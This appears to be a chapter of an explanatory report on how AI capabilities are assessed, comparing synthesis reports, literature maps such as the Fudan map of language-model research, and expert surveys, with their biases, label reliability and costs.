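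A team of more than 30 people writes the *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from over 100 experts. Outside specialists review the early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then comment on the whole draft. The writers consider the comments but decide for themselves what to change. The second edition, from February 2026, covers evidence published before December 2025.

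Bengio and colleagues compare different kinds of evidence about the same capability and look for discrepancies, rather than placing AI on a scale. On programming, for instance, they report rising benchmark scores and studies in which developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. They also report a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed it was helping. Another study found that an AI agent's code worked but needed a lot of human effort before it was usable in a real project. They conclude that there is an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do better in tests than in real work.

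A synthesis can also collect limits that a single score would hide. In one study cited in the report, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% about Ethiopia. An Ethiopian ministry would want to know this before relying on a general language rating.

The nearest thing to a rating in the report is a table of what most experts agree AI can and cannot do:

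| Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|
| Converse fluently in many languages | Carry out projects of several days independently |
| Write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks | Write text without false statements with very high reliability |
| Create realistic images and short videos | Do useful work with robots, such as housework |
| Solve exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level | Solve maths and science problems that require novel insight |
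| Contribute to research, for example by reviewing literature | Perform as well in languages with little online presence as in English |

The table is easy to understand, but it has no levels, so it can't show AI getting closer to something it cannot yet do. It also dates quickly. By the end of 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the entry on novel insight was out of date less than a year after publication.

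The United Nations has since started its own synthesis. Its General Assembly appointed 40 experts to assess existing research on AI. They first met in March 2026 and released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report represents a broad consensus, but members don't have to agree with every point. This lets 40 people publish together after three months, but readers can't tell which statements about capabilities some members doubted.

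The panel relies heavily on benchmarks to assess general progress. For example, it reports that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. It also uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The panel acknowledges benchmarks' weaknesses, including contamination and saturation. Still, a synthesis of benchmark scores can't be much more valid than the benchmarks themselves, even if all 40 experts agree on it.

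The two reports are not independent either. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, are also members of the UN panel, and the panel's report cites the earlier one several times. Both reports mention the finding that AI agents did better than human researchers on two-hour AI research tasks but were less successful on eight-hour tasks. A reader of both might think two groups had confirmed this, but the groups had only read the same research.

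The United Nations panel treats that finding as a minimum for what AI can do now, because AI has improved since the experiment.

Neither report solves the problem of keeping up to date. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "no single, comprehensive, and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities", and describe existing reviews, including their own, as static snapshots. They add that there is no widely accepted way of dividing AI's abilities into capabilities. This makes updating harder, because a new review may sort the evidence differently from the last, and readers then can't compare the two.

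The UN panel plans to update its work during the year and publish short briefs on particular subjects. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A brief from November 2026 examines what countries need to benefit from AI (UNIN, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). It does not reassess each capability, which would require someone to go through the whole list again whenever an important model or paper appeared.

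### What reviewers don't get to read

Publication bias is the distortion that occurs when some results are more likely to be published than others. Researchers have little reason to write about systems that didn't work, and magazines have little reason to print such articles. Elliott partly wanted this selection, because he was looking for the most advanced work. It does no harm when the question is whether anyone has ever managed a task, but it badly distorts estimates of how reliably AI can do such tasks, because the failures are missing.

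Papers that test existing products may instead lead a reviewer to underestimate AI. When researchers test an existing chatbot on medical diagnosis, for example, a surprising failure may be the most interesting result. The reviewer should at least keep these papers separate from those about new systems, which may lead her to overestimate AI, because the errors won't necessarily cancel out.

Companies don't have to publish what they know about their AI models, and the UN panel reports that they produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use internally. If these are better than the released versions, a synthesis of public research will rate capabilities too low. The UN panel also says that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Developers may prefer to share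 good results, which would make the rating too high. Reading the published papers more carefully can't correct either error.

### Old models in new papers

Even complete and honest papers may describe outdated AI. *Frontier Lag*, which David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor published in September 2026, measures how far the literature on language models trails the best models.

They searched OpenAlex, a large database of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". This produced 112,303 candidate records. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. A check of two subject areas suggested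 that the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers from 2023 onwards.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the best model tested and looked up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They subtracted this from the score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test:

gap = score of the best available model − score of the best model tested

If researchers tested a model with a score of 140 when one with 150 was available, the gap would be 10 points. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. It was 1.12 points or less in a quarter of the papers and 16.72 or more in another quarter. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year.

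The UN panel's report makes it possible to convert this gap into time, because it states that the best models have improved by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. At that speed, 10.45 points correspond to

10.45 / 15.3 ≈ 0.68 years

or about eight months of progress.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available stated when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, unless the model had come out later than that. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and when they assumed no delay, it rose to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, less than three months of progress. This may mean that 180 days is too short, or that researchers who are careful enough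 to give the date are also more likely to test a recent model.

Vague model names are another source of error. Many papers say only "ChatGPT", which *Frontier Lag* counts as GPT-3.5, an old model. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead matched the name to different models according to the date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points. The gap is probably real under any reasonable assumption, but 10.45 is too uncertain for a planner to add to old results as a precise correction.

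The delay is longer for someone reading a paper on the day it appears, because the best models keep improving during review. *Frontier Lag* also compares the models in newly published papers with the best models in the month of publication. The average gap was 7.64 points in April 2023 and 22.46 points in April 2026, which is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A synthesis adds more delay. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared about two months after its cut-off date for evidence, which is quick for a document with so many reviewers.

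A delay would matter less if papers made clear which model they were about. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class, and such claims have become more common. In their hypothetical example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and rather old model, without reasoning or web search, and the abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at it, and a doctor or an official may believe this without learning which model the researchers used.

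A reviewer can avoid this mistake by ignoring the paper's general conclusion and recording the exact model, date and settings, but papers often omit these details. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Without this information, the reviewer may not know which mode the result applies to.

Gringras and Salahshoor emphasise that a conclusion based on an outdated model isn't necessarily false. A newer model might fail at the same diagnosis. They didn't repeat the experiments with newer models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions have become false. They found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how outdated the tested models were, so a reviewer can't assume that the pessimistic papers are the outdated ones.

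If a 2023 model could do something, the best current models can probably do it too, so the result is still useful as a minimum, at least under the conditions of the original test. If the 2023 model failed, someone has to repeat the test with a current one.

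## What does it show when research on a capability is dense or absent?

A reviewer who can't read thousands of papers can still count them by capability. The resulting literature map shows which capabilities researchers have studied but, unlike a rating, doesn't show how well AI performs on them.

### Evidence gap maps

The method comes from medicine, education and development research, which also have more studies than anyone can read. *Evidence and gap maps* (Saran and White, 2018) traces it to 2003, when a group at Yale mapped research on complementary and alternative medicine. In 2010, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which supports evaluations of development projects, produced its first "evidence gap map", on how agricultural projects affect health and nutrition.

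An evidence gap map is usually a grid with interventions in the rows and outcomes in the columns. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) shows part of a map about homelessness, whose rows include addiction support and whose columns include housing stability. Each square contains bubbles. A larger bubble means more studies, and its colour shows how much confidence those studies deserve.

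An empty square means that the search found no studies of whether addiction support helps people keep a home, not that it doesn't help. Even twenty studies in the square wouldn't mean that it helps, because they could all have found no effect. White and colleagues say that even a map of effectiveness studies doesn't show effectiveness. *Interventions to increase youth employment*, for example, lists studies but not the size of the effects they found. Saran and White report that people who commission such maps often misunderstand this.

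A map can mislead even as a count of research, because several papers may come from the same study. About 20 papers on the homelessness map, for example, come from a single experiment in five Canadian cities.

*Evidence gap map of performance measurement and management in primary care* distinguishes absolute gaps, where studies are lacking, from synthesis gaps, where studies exist but nobody has yet reviewed them well. A ministry that finds a synthesis gap in research on AI can ask someone to read the existing papers, but it has to pay for new tests if the gap is absolute.

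### How the Fudan map was made

Fang and colleagues at Fudan University applied the idea to language models. They drew their list of capabilities from psychology and neuroscience, starting with textbooks and then having ten research assistants search for influential work on each candidate. The list has 14 domains, divided into 91 subskills. One domain, for example, is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know or believe, and one of its six subskills concerns false beliefs.

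Starting from psychology was important because a list taken from AI papers would leave out any capability that AI researchers have ignored. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) started from papers instead, collecting capability terms from 5,683 of them and merging the terms into 45 capabilities. This suited their purpose of studying what happens inside the models, but their list could not have shown which capabilities were missing from the papers entirely.

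Fang and colleagues used three language models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to screen 31,505 papers from four large AI conferences (ACL, AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2023 and 2025. The models processed every paper separately with the same instructions. The screening kept the 15,934 papers that were mainly about language models and examined or tried to improve at least one capability on the list.

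For each domain that a paper covered, the models also labelled the evidence as strong or weak. Evidence is strong if the paper studies the capability directly, for example with a test designed for it, and weak if the capability only plays a supporting role. The label doesn't measure how convincing the evidence is, so a badly designed experiment on sarcasm would still count as strong. Evidence gap maps use colours to show confidence in the evidence, but the Fudan map has no equivalent.

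The instructions to the models also included a warning about engineering terms. "Attention" is the name of a component of most language models, so a paper on making this component faster repeats the word many times without being about the ability to ignore distractions.

When the three models agreed well enough, a paper got each domain label that at least two of them chose. This settled 22,922 papers. The other 8,583, or 27% of the total, went to a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with the three sets of labels. The first three models presumably agreed easily on many irrelevant papers, so the fourth model's share may be higher among the papers that stayed on the map. If all the disputed papers stayed, it decided the labels of more than half the papers on the map.

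### What the counts look like

| Domain | Papers that study it directly | Share of 15,934 | Papers with only weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language semantics (what words and sentences mean) | 3,551 | 22.3% | 2,764 |
| Reasoning | 3,388 | 21.3% | 1,126 |
| Planning and decision-making | 2,149 | 13.5% | 1,302 |
| Perception | 1,954 | 12.3% | 4,546 |
| Memory | 916 | 5.7% | 475 |
| Attention | 722 | 4.5% | 344 |
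| Language pragmatics (hints, irony, politeness) | 560 | 3.5% | 2,192 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 482 | 3.0% | 285 |
| Social reasoning and interaction | 281 | 1.8% | 80 |
| Emotion | 162 | 1.0% | 35 |
| Theory of mind | 114 | 0.7% | 25 |
| Moral reasoning | 100 | 0.6% | 34 |
| Cultural competence | 95 | 0.6% | 34 |
| Creativity and innovation | 75 | 0.5% | 14 |

There are 47 times as many papers on language semantics as on creativity. The percentages don't add up to 100%, partly because a paper can belong to several domains and many papers don't study any capability directly. Fang and colleagues divide the domains into three layers, in which 3,239, 5,294 and 2,937 papers have at least one strong label. These add up to 11,470, which may count some papers more than once, so at least 4,464 papers, or 28% of the map, have no strong label. A stricter selection would have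 made every share in the table larger, so the order of the domains is more informative than the exact percentages.

Research within a domain can also be narrow. All 100 papers on moral reasoning deal with moral judgement, but only 20 deal with whether a model sticks to its principles and 11 with whether it acts on them. Of the 162 papers on emotion, 161 deal with recognising emotions and 27 with using them, for example to help solve a problem. A planner who looked only at the domains could easily believe that researchers had studied whether AI behaves morally, when they had mostly studied its moral judgement.

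Fang and colleagues also measured which domains researchers study together. They use lift, which compares the number of papers on both domains with the number we would expect if the two were unrelated:

lift = papers on both / (papers on A × papers on B / all papers)

There are 114 papers on theory of mind and 281 on social reasoning. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 114 × 281 / 15,934 ≈ 2 papers on both. There are actually 62, so the lift is about 31, the highest of any pair with at least 20 papers in common. Language semantics and reasoning have 1,864 papers in common, but we would expect 755 by chance, so their lift is only 2.5.

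The two pairs overlap to a similar degree. About 54% of the papers on theory of mind are also about social reasoning, and 55% of those on reasoning are also about language semantics. The first pair's lift is twelve times as high because few papers are about social reasoning, so hardly any overlap would occur by chance. Part of the first pair's overlap comes from the definitions. The subskills of social reasoning include understanding another person's perspective, which is very close to theory of mind, so a paper on one will often get both labels. White and colleagues recommend categories that don't overlap, partly to avoid such ambiguity.

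### Can the labels be trusted?

To check the labels, Fang and colleagues had two experts in cognitive science independently assess 50 papers. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (kappa = 0.70), which suggests that people can apply the categories consistently. Fang and colleagues present the exercise as an evaluation of the models' work, but they don't report how well the models agreed with the experts, so we don't know how accurate the labels on the map are.

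*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a similar study, reports both figures. It used a language model to identify the work activities in conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot and had people label 195 of the conversations. The kappa was about 0.51 between people and 0.40 between people and the model, so the model agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The raw agreement between people and the model was well over 90%, but this isn't impressive. Each conversation involved only a few of the 332 possible activities, so two labellers could agree on nearly all of them just by answering "no" almost every time.

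Agreement among the three models can't replace this comparison. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which also used several language models to score texts, acknowledges that agreement among the models is evidence of reproducibility across models but doesn't validate the scores against human judgement. If all three models label any paper about generating ideas as research on creativity, a vote among them won't correct the mistake.

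Such mistakes matter most in domains with few papers. If the models wrongly gave a strong creativity label to 0.5% of the 15,934 papers, they would add about 80 papers, more than the 75 on the map. The same error rate would add only about 2% to the count for language semantics.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with the same problem in another setting, where a language model looks for rare violations of a platform's rules. Suppose that θ is the true share of papers on a topic, r is the share of those papers that the models find, and f is the share of all other papers that they wrongly include. The measured share m is then

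m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

The table applies this to two domains, assuming the models find 90% of the papers that belong in each. The error rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Other papers wrongly included | True number on creativity | True number on language semantics |
|---|---|---|
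| 0% | 83 | 3,946 |
| 0.2% | 48 | 3,919 |
| 0.4% | 13 | 3,892 |

An error rate of 0.4% sounds excellent, but it would mean that most of the 75 creativity papers were about something else.

The real number of false labels may be much lower, because a label usually needed two votes. If each of three models independently made this mistake on 0.5% of the papers, two or more would make it on the same paper only about once in 13,000 papers, which would add one paper to the map. But models with similar training and identical instructions probably find the same papers confusing, so the real number is probably between one and 80. The models may also have missed papers. If they found only half of the papers on creativity and wrongly included none, the real total would be 150. Creativity would still be a rare topic, but we can't conclude that it is studied less than cultural competence because it has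 75 papers in the map and cultural competence has 95.

The experts' sample of 50 papers was much too small to settle this. Unless Fang and colleagues deliberately included more papers from rare domains, it would contain on average about 0.1 papers on creativity, and only one or two in total from the six domains with shares below 2%. Showing with the rule of three that false labels affect fewer than 0.1% of papers would require 3,000 papers that experts consider irrelevant to creativity, with the models having given none of them the creativity label.

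Two experts could find the false labels by reading the 75 papers, which would take a few days rather than months, but this wouldn't reveal the papers that the models missed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), on the risks of using language models to label texts, recommends collecting as many high-quality expert labels as feasible. In the rare domains, experts could check every paper on the map.

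### Research intensity and jobs

An earlier paper, *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), used the amount of research to estimate which jobs AI would affect. It linked 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities (not the same as Fudan's 14 domains), and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. The abilities were a useful intermediate step because few benchmarks resemble a task at work. For example, Go is not part of most jobs, but playing it well requires planning, which many jobs also require.

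Six annotators decided which abilities each task requires. They worked separately, discussed the results and then chose again. An ability counted if at least two annotators chose it. Teaching people, for example, required memory, comprehension, communication and what Tolan and colleagues call "mind modelling and social interaction". AI specialists did the same for the benchmarks.

The team then counted how many documents mentioned each benchmark in AITopics, an online archive of news, blog posts and research about AI. An ability's research intensity depends on the number of documents about the benchmarks that require it. To get an occupation's exposure to AI, they multiplied the intensity of each ability by its importance in that occupation and added up the results:

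exposure = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₄a₁₄

Here a is an ability's research intensity and w is its importance to an occupation, with the weights for each occupation adding up to 1. Suppose comprehension has an intensity of 0.20 and social interaction has an intensity of 0.01. A job that requires only comprehension scores 0.20, while one that requires both equally scores 0.105. The second job looks about half as exposed only because researchers pay little attention to social interaction.

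Tolan and colleagues found the most research on abilities such as visual processing, attention and search, and comprehension, and almost none on social interaction or metacognition. In their results, doctors, teachers and office clerks were more exposed to AI than cleaners and waiters, mainly because the first three jobs rely more on abilities that deal with ideas.

Document counts are a rough measure of research. The archive includes news, so a famous match can raise the count as much as a scientific advance. In the examples Tolan and colleagues show, Go has an average share of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for ImageNet, a collection of pictures central to computer vision research. Go's share may be inflated because "go" is also a common English word. The researchers also compared their counts with Google searches for the same benchmarks and found a moderate correlation of 0.43, or 0.68 without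 the benchmarks that were rarely searched for. This supports the counts as a measure of attention, but a task can get a lot of attention even if AI can't do it.

The intensities are also relative. The shares for planning and comprehension fell slightly between 2008 and 2018, but AI research was growing so fast that the amount of work on both still increased.

Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that research intensity isn't progress, but they assume that high intensity corresponds to breakthroughs or significant progress with short-term applications. They also conclude that AI is unlikely to affect abilities for dealing with people soon. By 2024, however, Tomlinson and colleagues found that communicating and teaching or explaining were among the things Copilot did most often and most successfully. Explaining in a chat is only a small part of a teacher's job, and it may require little social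 ability. But Tolan's annotators had linked teaching to social interaction, so the lack of research on that ability was a poor reason to expect little change.

### Four explanations for the same map

Research on a capability can be dense because AI is good at it. Language semantics is probably an example, since models now converse fluently in many languages. Success attracts more researchers, who try the models on new languages and kinds of text.

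Research on a capability can also be dense because AI is not yet good enough at it. The Fudan map has 2,149 papers on planning and decision-making, yet none of the six models that Epoch AI recently tested on its own staff's work met the standard for an employee. Planning may not have been the only reason they fell short, but it is not a solved problem in the way that grammar is.

Thin research on a capability may mean that general models learned it without dedicated work. Nobody needed a research programme on writing birthday poems, for example, because models learned to write them from their general training data. Something similar may be true of creativity. Fang and colleagues define it partly as generating new ideas or methods to solve complex problems, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This took effort, but the work would probably appear on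 the map under reasoning.

Finally, research on a capability may be thin because nobody can study it yet. For example, to test whether an AI tutor can keep a pupil's trust for a whole school year, researchers would need a system that could tutor the same pupil for months. They are more likely to choose a question they can answer sooner.

Tolan and colleagues note that problems usually get less attention when AI has already solved them or when they are too hard for current methods. If so, research on a capability should start thin, become dense as AI begins to make progress, and thin out again once little is left to discover. The Fudan map adds up three years of papers, so it can't show whether research on a capability is growing or declining. Researchers may also neglect a topic for other reasons, such as lack of funding, or publish their work on it in psychology journals.

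The number of papers can't tell us whether a thin capability came free or is still out of reach. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × P(count if it came free) / P(count if nobody can begin)

There are 100 papers on moral reasoning. If we think each explanation had a 10% chance of producing about that many, the ratio of those chances is 1, so the count doesn't change the odds. We could use the count to favour one explanation only if we knew how much research each usually produces, and nobody seems to have measured that.

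Other evidence can separate the explanations. The table shows what we would expect to find in each case.

| Case | In the papers | In tests of current models | In everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and solved | Mostly successes, then harder versions of the task | Success even on hard tasks | Common, with little checking |
| Dense and unsolved | Partial successes and recurring failures | Success on easier tasks | Common, but people correct the results |
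| Thin because it came free | A few successes with ordinary general models | Success without special training | Common |
| Thin because nobody can begin | Failures, or very simplified tasks | Failure even on easy tasks | Rare or unsuccessful |

The first step is to read the few existing papers and note which models they tested, since current models may succeed where older ones failed. Next, someone can try a current model on a small set of tasks, including easy ones so that a floor effect doesn't make a weak capability look like a missing one. If there is no way to set up even an easy task, that is evidence that nobody can begin, and an expert may be able to explain what is missing.

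The weak labels on the Fudan map are also suggestive. Language pragmatics has 560 papers that study it directly and 2,192 with weak labels, in which it only plays a supporting role. Researchers may be relying on models to handle politeness and hints while they study something else, as we would expect if models acquired the capability without dedicated work. Theory of mind has only 25 papers with weak labels, so there is no similar sign for it. Neither count is strong evidence, because a paper can also get a weak label when the capability is merely part of the context.

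Usage data can show that AI is doing something few researchers have studied. Tomlinson and colleagues analysed about 200,000 Copilot conversations from the first nine months of 2024. They used a language model to judge whether each task had been completed, and its judgements correlated well with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across work activities. But completion is difficult to judge, and in a later check on other conversations, agreement between two people had a kappa of only 0.25. Low use is also hard to interpret, because people may never have tried AI for a task it could do well.

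### What isn't on the map

These explanations don't apply to research that the map excludes. Fang and colleagues left out papers that were only about embodied systems, such as robots. They also omitted fine motor skills from their list of capabilities because they judged that these skills have no meaningful equivalent in a language model's behaviour. Research on robots can appear on the map only when a language model is central to the work.

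The map also depends on which conferences it covers. It leaves out journals and ICLR, a major AI conference that Sun and colleagues used, and it can't include work that companies don't publish.

White and colleagues warn about a similar mistake with evidence gap maps. If a map contains only reviews, an empty square shows a gap in reviews, though there may be plenty of original studies. Likewise, a gap on the Fudan map is a gap in language-model papers at four conferences. A ministry that wants to know whether AI can lift patients or cut hair would need a map of robotics research, with categories for strength, touch and dexterity.

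## What does each method cost, and why are expert surveys hard to scale?

All three methods require money, specialists' time and waiting, but at different stages. Building a benchmark is expensive, but running another model on it can be cheap. An expert survey costs about as much the tenth time as the first, because each new generation of AI needs new ratings. In a literature map, language models can do the labelling for little money, so most of the effort goes into defining the categories and checking the labels, which people do.

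### How AIFS tried to recruit more experts

In 2022, AIFS tested whether it could survey many more experts than its regular group of about a dozen. The new experts had a month to rate AI on 20 science questions from PISA, online and without a meeting. The survey was still long and complex, and they also had to outline an AI system for the test and explain their ratings.

Baret and colleagues report that the team approached 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries. Its regular experts had recommended 119 of them, and the team found the other 51 through laboratory websites, conference participant lists and similar sources. It recruited graduate students separately, through university forums and its regular experts, and offered them EUR 250 each.

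| | Recommended experts | Other experts | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | 119 | 51 | unknown |
| Answered | 34 | 10 | 19 |
| Completed the survey | 13 | 5 | 15 |

Of the 170 experienced experts, 44 answered the first email and 18 completed the survey. The completion rate was much higher among students, at 15 of 19, but these 19 had already volunteered, and nobody knows how many others ignored the invitation.

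Recommendations are a good way to find experts, but Baret and colleagues' survey shows little sign that they persuade people to take part. Baret and colleagues think recommendations were important because 77% of the experts who answered had one. However, 70% of those approached also had one, and the difference in response rates was not statistically significant. Of the recommended experts, 11% completed the survey, compared with 10% of the others.

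The second email explained the survey and what the expert would get for completing it. The team had randomly divided the 44 experts who answered into four groups of 11. It offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, the third both and the fourth neither. The group offered both had the highest completion rate, and more than half of those offered only money finished. Fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship finished, and the rate was also low in the group offered neither.

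These results imply that at least 13 of the 22 people offered money completed the survey, compared with at most 5 of the other 22. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time, so money probably helped. The groups were too small to show whether offering co-authorship as well as money helps more than money alone.

At the end of the survey, however, the experts most often said they had taken part because the assessment and its questions interested them. Interest may well explain why they answered the first email, but not the difference between groups that the team had formed at random.

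Most of those who dropped out wrote to say so, usually citing a lack of time or interest. Fifteen of them still wanted to meet the team and hear about the project. Experts in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy, and EUR 800 may also have been too little for them. Their reluctance affects validity as well as cost, because company researchers are most likely to know what unreleased systems can do.

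Like AIFS, other expert surveys have had low response rates. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate priorities for AI safety research, and 53 took part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a 10% response rate from 1,090 emails. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), only 6.2% of the AI researchers invited took part, despite a payment of $50 each.

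### Rating every task in O\*NET

Suppose a ministry wants experts to rate AI on every work task in O\*NET. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Augmented Human Capital*, counts 18,796 of them. Let 12 experts rate each task, let each expert rate 100 tasks in one sitting, and let the ministry pay EUR 800 per sitting, as AIFS did. Then it needs

18,796 × 12 = 225,552 ratings

225,552 / 100 ≈ 2,256 sittings

2,256 × EUR 800 ≈ EUR 1.8 million

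A government could pay this, but it would struggle to find the people. If each expert sat once and 18 out of every 170 completed the work, the ministry would have to approach

2,256 / (18/170) ≈ 21,000 experts.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives an idea of how many that is. It surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 15% response rate for this survey, so it must have invited about 18,500 people. The ministry would need more people than that, and would need them again for the next round.

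The figure of 21,000 is probably too high, because half of the AIFS experts were not offered money. At the completion rate of those who were, the ministry would need to approach about 15,000 experts. If each expert also agreed to ten sittings, that number would fall to about 1,500, but each participant would have to give 1,000 ratings.

The fees, however, are probably too low. AIFS paid EUR 800 for 20 questions, or EUR 40 per rating, and at that price the ratings would cost EUR 9 million. The regular group rated 113 questions in the adult skills study, so experts can manage about 100, but those experts were already committed to the project. Neither total includes the cost of the staff who recruit the experts, explain the task and chase late answers.

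### Fewer experts, or fewer questions for each

Small panels may be good enough. Staneva compares the 12 regular experts with the 33 new participants, who included students, on their average confidence that AI could answer the PISA questions.

| Questions | 12 regular experts | 33 new participants |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

She concludes that more experts do not add value, and AIFS went back to small groups. But the new participants gave lower ratings at every level, and the gap was widest on the hard questions. Individual experts' averages in the literacy and science studies had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If we use this figure, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

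16 × √(1/12 + 1/33) ≈ 5 points.

Differences of 5 to 11 points could therefore be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that the two groups agreed closely. A panel of 12 can probably tell a ministry whether AI is nearer 50% or 80%, but it can't reliably detect a five-point rise since last year.

Larger panels reduce chance differences but don't correct a misleading question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in what year machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. They gave others fixed years and asked for the probability. The first version gave an answer of 17 years and the second 34. More than 1,700 people answered one version or the other, and adding more would not have removed the difference.

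The O\*NET example already assumes small panels. Cutting each panel from 12 experts to 4 would reduce the ministry's bill to about EUR 600,000. But if the experts' ratings varied as much as in the earlier studies, the standard error of each panel's average would rise from about 5 points to about 8.

Another option is to give each expert only some of the questions. Baret and colleagues considered this but objected that it requires a large sample, because the organisers have to estimate the answers each expert didn't give. They also couldn't sort questions neatly by speciality, since a question with a picture may require expertise in both vision and language.

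O'Brien and colleagues let experts choose which of 105 research areas to rate. Over ten weeks, 53 participants produced 546 assessments, about five per area. The analysis excluded areas with two or fewer ratings, and the top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance. Letting experts choose also means that the people who work on a topic decide how important it is. Asking each expert to rate only a subset shortens the survey for them but doesn't reduce the total number of ratings needed, and in the O\*NET example each expert already rates only 100 tasks.

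Very large surveys also ask each person about only some of the tasks. Grace and colleagues had 39 tasks but asked each researcher about only four, which gave them around 250 estimates per task. If 2,778 people rated four tasks each and the ministry needed 12 ratings per task, they would cover 926 tasks, about 5% of O\*NET. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do a task, which is not quite the same as rating what it can do now.

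A standing panel avoids the need to recruit experts again for each survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey every month for at least three years. From a pool of about 4,000 people, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. The institute pays them partly according to how accurate their forecasts are. Paying for accuracy would be harder with capability ratings, because a rating can't be checked unless someone later tests AI on the task.

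Even this panel has trouble reaching company researchers. People at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. The institute gives more weight to underrepresented groups and finds that this hardly changes the results, but weighting can't recover what the missing people know. If all 339 experts rated ten O\*NET tasks every month, they would take five and a half years to produce the 225,552 ratings, and the first ratings would be too outdated to use long before they finished.

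The total falls substantially only if experts rate fewer things. Twelve experts could place AI on the OECD's nine scales with 108 judgements, though each would take far more thought than a question about a single task.

### Cheaper raters

Graduate students could do the O\*NET sittings for EUR 564,000 at the AIFS rate of EUR 250. AIFS combined the students' answers with the experienced experts', so its results don't show how much less accurate students alone would be.

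Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, cost far less. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) paid them $0.012 per judgement to check whether test questions were clearly written. At this price, 225,552 ratings would cost about $2,700. But the same project recruited three experienced annotators to check whether the answers were correct. Anyone who reads well can judge whether a question is clear, but a rater has to know about robots and pipes to judge whether a robot can fit a pipe. Baret and colleagues doubted that crowdsourcing would find enough people with such knowledge.

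A little evidence shows how far the public's judgements differ from those of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked what score AI would reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, the test of advanced mathematics. The median expert said 75% and the median member of the public said 50%. The United Nations panel already reported a top score of 88% in 2026, so both forecasts were too low, and the public's was further off. Skilled forecasters without special knowledge of AI came closer than the public to the experts' answers on most questions. However, they spent about twice as long as the experts on each survey, so they are not an especially cheap substitute.

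Language models are cheaper still. Espinal Maya had Claude Haiku 4.5 score all 18,796 tasks from 0 to 100, once for how much AI could help a worker and once for how far it could replace one. Capability ratings differ slightly from these scores, but the procedure would be the same. *FinInteract* (2026) lists the price of GPT-5-mini, a small model, as $0.25 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $2 per million written. At those prices, rating all the tasks would cost about $10 if the model read 500 tokens and wrote 200 for each.

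A second Claude model rescored about a fifth of the tasks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.76 but differed systematically by 8.6 points. The models agreed fairly well on the order of the tasks but less well on the level, which is what a capability rating is supposed to give. Both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, so running them 12 times would not be equivalent to asking 12 experts.

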